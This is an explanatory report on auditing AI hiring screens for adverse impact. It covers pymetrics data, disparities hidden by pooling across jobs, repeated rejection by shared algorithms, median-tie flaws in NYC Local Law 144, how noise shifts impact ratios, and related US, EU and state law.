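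In the Ghana experiment, by contrast, graders rarely took GPT-4's advice, perhaps because they had entered their own grade before they saw it. An employer could likewise have recruiters record a judgment before they see the model's score, at least for a sample of applications. The sample would also show how often the recruiters' judgments differ from the model's scores, and whether they differ more for one group of candidates.

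Reviewers can do little for applicants whose applications they never open. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking. The study involved fewer applications per job than large employers receive, so the share may be lower at those employers.

### Four million applications to 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier on the game results of at least 50 current employees and of random people from its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5, about 58% of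 the total. Pymetrics did not use language models, so the study can't show how often they disadvantage a group, but its lessons about auditing apply to any score.

The researchers used the standard test in US employment law:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

A group faces adverse impact if the ratio of its recommendation rate to the highest group's rate is below 0.8 (the four-fifths rule) and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, the vendor recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90, so the pooled data show no adverse impact by this definition.

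The results were different when calculated separately for each position. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. Equal recommendation rates in those positions would have advanced another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates.

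An invented example shows how pooling can hide this. Each group sends 100 applications for each job.

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 | 80 | 0.75, against Group A |
| Finance | 80 | 60 | 0.75, against Group B |
| Both jobs | 140 | 140 | 1.00 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for a general audience, uses a similar example. It also reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact against them. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%.

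Testing hundreds of positions for adverse impact will flag some by chance. Correcting for this lowered the share of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. But about 60% of applicants gave no race, so the study probably missed some affected positions. Adverse impact also does not prove illegal discrimination, because an employer can defend a test that is necessary for the job.

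Pooling can also create a disparity where there is none. Suppose a model scores engineers at about 80 and nurses at about 60, with no difference between men and women in either job. If 80 men and 20 women apply as engineers and 20 men and 80 women as nurses, the pooled median lies between 60 and 80, so 80% of the men and 20% of the women score above it, a ratio of 0.25. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each job, even though smaller samples make it less certain.

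### Rejected by every employer

The pymetrics data include each person's results across employers. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, these shares would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline with each position's actual rejection rate, and the share of people rejected everywhere was higher than that baseline at every number of applications.

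This is partly because pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so different classifiers scored the same results. Also, 42 of its models served more than one employer, and a rejection by one of these models at one company meant a rejection at the others.

The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US employers. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every employer rejected matched what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is weaker evidence against shared algorithms than it seems, because the fictitious applicants were designed to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree about. Real applicants differ, and even separate, accurate screens would often reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they can't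 tell how much of the extra rejection was a mistake.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Each applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them, but people apply for a limited range of jobs. When they restricted the simulation to jobs related to those each person had applied for, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

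*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, questions whether shared algorithms leave more people without work. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up jobless whether or not employers share an algorithm. The stronger objection is then that a shared algorithm could concentrate joblessness in one social group. But even if the total stays the same, repeated rejection still harms someone whom a shared error excludes.

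Language models could produce the same pattern if many employers used the same model, because one that undervalues a certain kind of resume would do so at every employer. Noise can then help a candidate just below the cutoff, such as Dmitri with his 37% chance of passing on any one run. If ten employers used the same noisy screen and cutoff, all ten would reject him only about 1% of the time, whereas with a perfectly repeatable screen all ten would always reject him. Making scores more repeatable without making them more accurate can therefore leave a wrongly rejected candidate worse off.

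### Ties at the median

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of many automated hiring tools. The auditor compares selection rates if the tool selects candidates or sorts them into groups, and scoring rates if it gives scores. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the scoring rate as the rate at which people in a category "receive a score above the sample's median score", so someone who scores exactly the median doesn't count toward it.

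This matters little when scores are spread out, but a great deal when most people have the same score. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 50 people, and 77 of the 100 get the median score. The interview audit found a similar concentration, with 77% of ratings at "Leaning Hire".

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 7 | 7 | |
| At the median | 37 | 40 | |
| Above the median | 6 | 3 | |
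| Rate above the median | 12% | 6% | 0.50 |
| Rate at or above the median | 86% | 86% | 1.00 |

The ratio is 0.50 by the city's definition, well below four-fifths, but 1.00 if the auditor also counts people at the median. The employer's cutoff determines which figure describes its practice. Group B gets half as many interviews as the other group if the employer interviews only people above the median, and the same number if it also interviews those at the median.

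The 0.50 ratio is also unreliable. A difference of 6 against 3 could easily be due to chance, and the city's rule doesn't require a significance test. If two of the 40 tied people in Group B scored one step higher on another run, the ratio would rise to 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83.

If scores collapse so far that more than half of all candidates get the highest score, the median is that score and nobody can be above it. Every group's scoring rate is then 0, and the ratio is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. This could happen in practice, since GPT-5 mini gave the top score to 78.9% of responses in one of the experiments on rating scales.

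Researchers sometimes mix the two definitions. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, compared nine language models with a scoring model made by their employer, the hiring-software company Eightfold. They define the scoring rate as the share of candidates above the median, but their method also counts a rating equal to the median as a selection. GPT-4o's rate was 68% for both men and women. At most half of a sample can be above its median, so this figure must include ties, and at least about 18% of GPT-4o's scores must have equalled the median.

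The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was between 0.64 and 0.81 for the language models and 0.96 for Eightfold's model. These figures could be higher or lower under the city's definition. They come from about 10,000 real applications for many different jobs, so differences in qualifications or in the jobs people applied for may explain part of the gaps. Eightfold was also testing its own product against competitors.

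Small groups also make the ratio unstable. A worked example in the Rules of the City of New York, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, has 168 applicants, and some of its categories contain only four people. If one person in such a category moves across the median, the category's scoring rate changes by 25 percentage points. Auditors may leave out categories with less than 2% of the data, but four people out of 168 are 2.4%, so this exclusion doesn't cover them.

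### Noise can make a screen look fairer

Random error usually shrinks the difference between two groups' pass rates. Suppose Group A's stable scores average 73 and Group B's average 67, both with a standard deviation of 10, and the cutoff is 70.

| Standard deviation of the error | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 55% | 45% | 0.81 |
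| Lottery with a 50% chance | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The noise lifts the ratio over the four-fifths line, although the model's stable scores still favor Group A by six points. An employer that later reduced the noise, for instance by averaging several runs, would see its impact ratio fall, even though the bias had been there from the start.

A good impact ratio is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of reliability. An auditor could calculate both from the same data by adding a few steps to the usual calculation.

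1. Score every applicant in the sample at least twice, with the full process from the original file.
2. Calculate the impact ratio for each job and each run, at the cutoff the employer really uses.
3. Report how many people in each group are tied at that cutoff.
4. Compare the size of the run-to-run error between groups.

If the ratio is 0.7 on one run and 0.9 on the next, the sample is too small or the scores are too noisy to support a conclusion. If it stays near 0.7 across runs, the employer should look for the cause in the criteria, the prompt or the model. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adding points to one group's scores to correct the ratio.

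### What the law requires

New York City's rule requires an auditor to calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, and to state how many people were left out because their category is unknown. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The rule doesn't require an employer to score anyone twice, or require evidence that the scores are accurate or predict job performance. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, so a tool that gave out random scores could comply.

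The audit must be no more than a year old. The rule doesn't address model updates within that year, although an update can make scores much stricter or reorder the candidates. The rule also lets a vendor pool data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish pooled ratios from those for each position. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data.

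The law applies only if the employer relies on the AI score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so many uses of AI scores fall outside it. Employers largely decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions. According to research that Bommasani and colleagues cite, this discretion has limited the law's effect.

The city has enforced the law since July 2023, but the state comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025 and criticized how the city handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement may become stricter, since WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, predicts that the responsible agency, which has more money and staff than before, will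 be more aggressive in general. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, but the study doesn't require employers to do more testing.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It classes AI systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article doesn't prescribe a repeat-rating test or a minimum reliability, but a provider would probably have to score some of the same material again to demonstrate consistency. The original timetable applied these duties from 2 August 2026, the date that Bommasani and colleagues give. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing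 them until as late as December 2027, so providers and employers need to check which date now applies to them.

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, including through tests that disproportionately exclude a group without being necessary for the job. Under the Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies issued in 1978, an employer whose test has adverse impact, meaning that it disproportionately excludes a group, generally has to show that the test is valid. The guidelines also call for estimates of reliability, where feasible, if the employer defends the test on the ground that its content matches the job. Repeat ratings could provide such an estimate, but the guidelines don't specify this method. If a test shows no adverse impact, the employer has no general duty under the guidelines to validate it, even if the scores are very noisy.

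Enforcement of this standard is uncertain. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in 2025, challenges the idea that an employer can be liable for unequal outcomes without intending to discriminate. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's effect on employment policy was still unclear. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue.

States are adding their own rules. Illinois's House Bill 3773, in force since January 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell people when they use it. The law doesn't require accuracy tests or repeat ratings. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also cites Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law that covers automated employment tools. The foundation expects employers that operate nationally to face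 further requirements within a year, and advises them to adapt their documentation to each jurisdiction.
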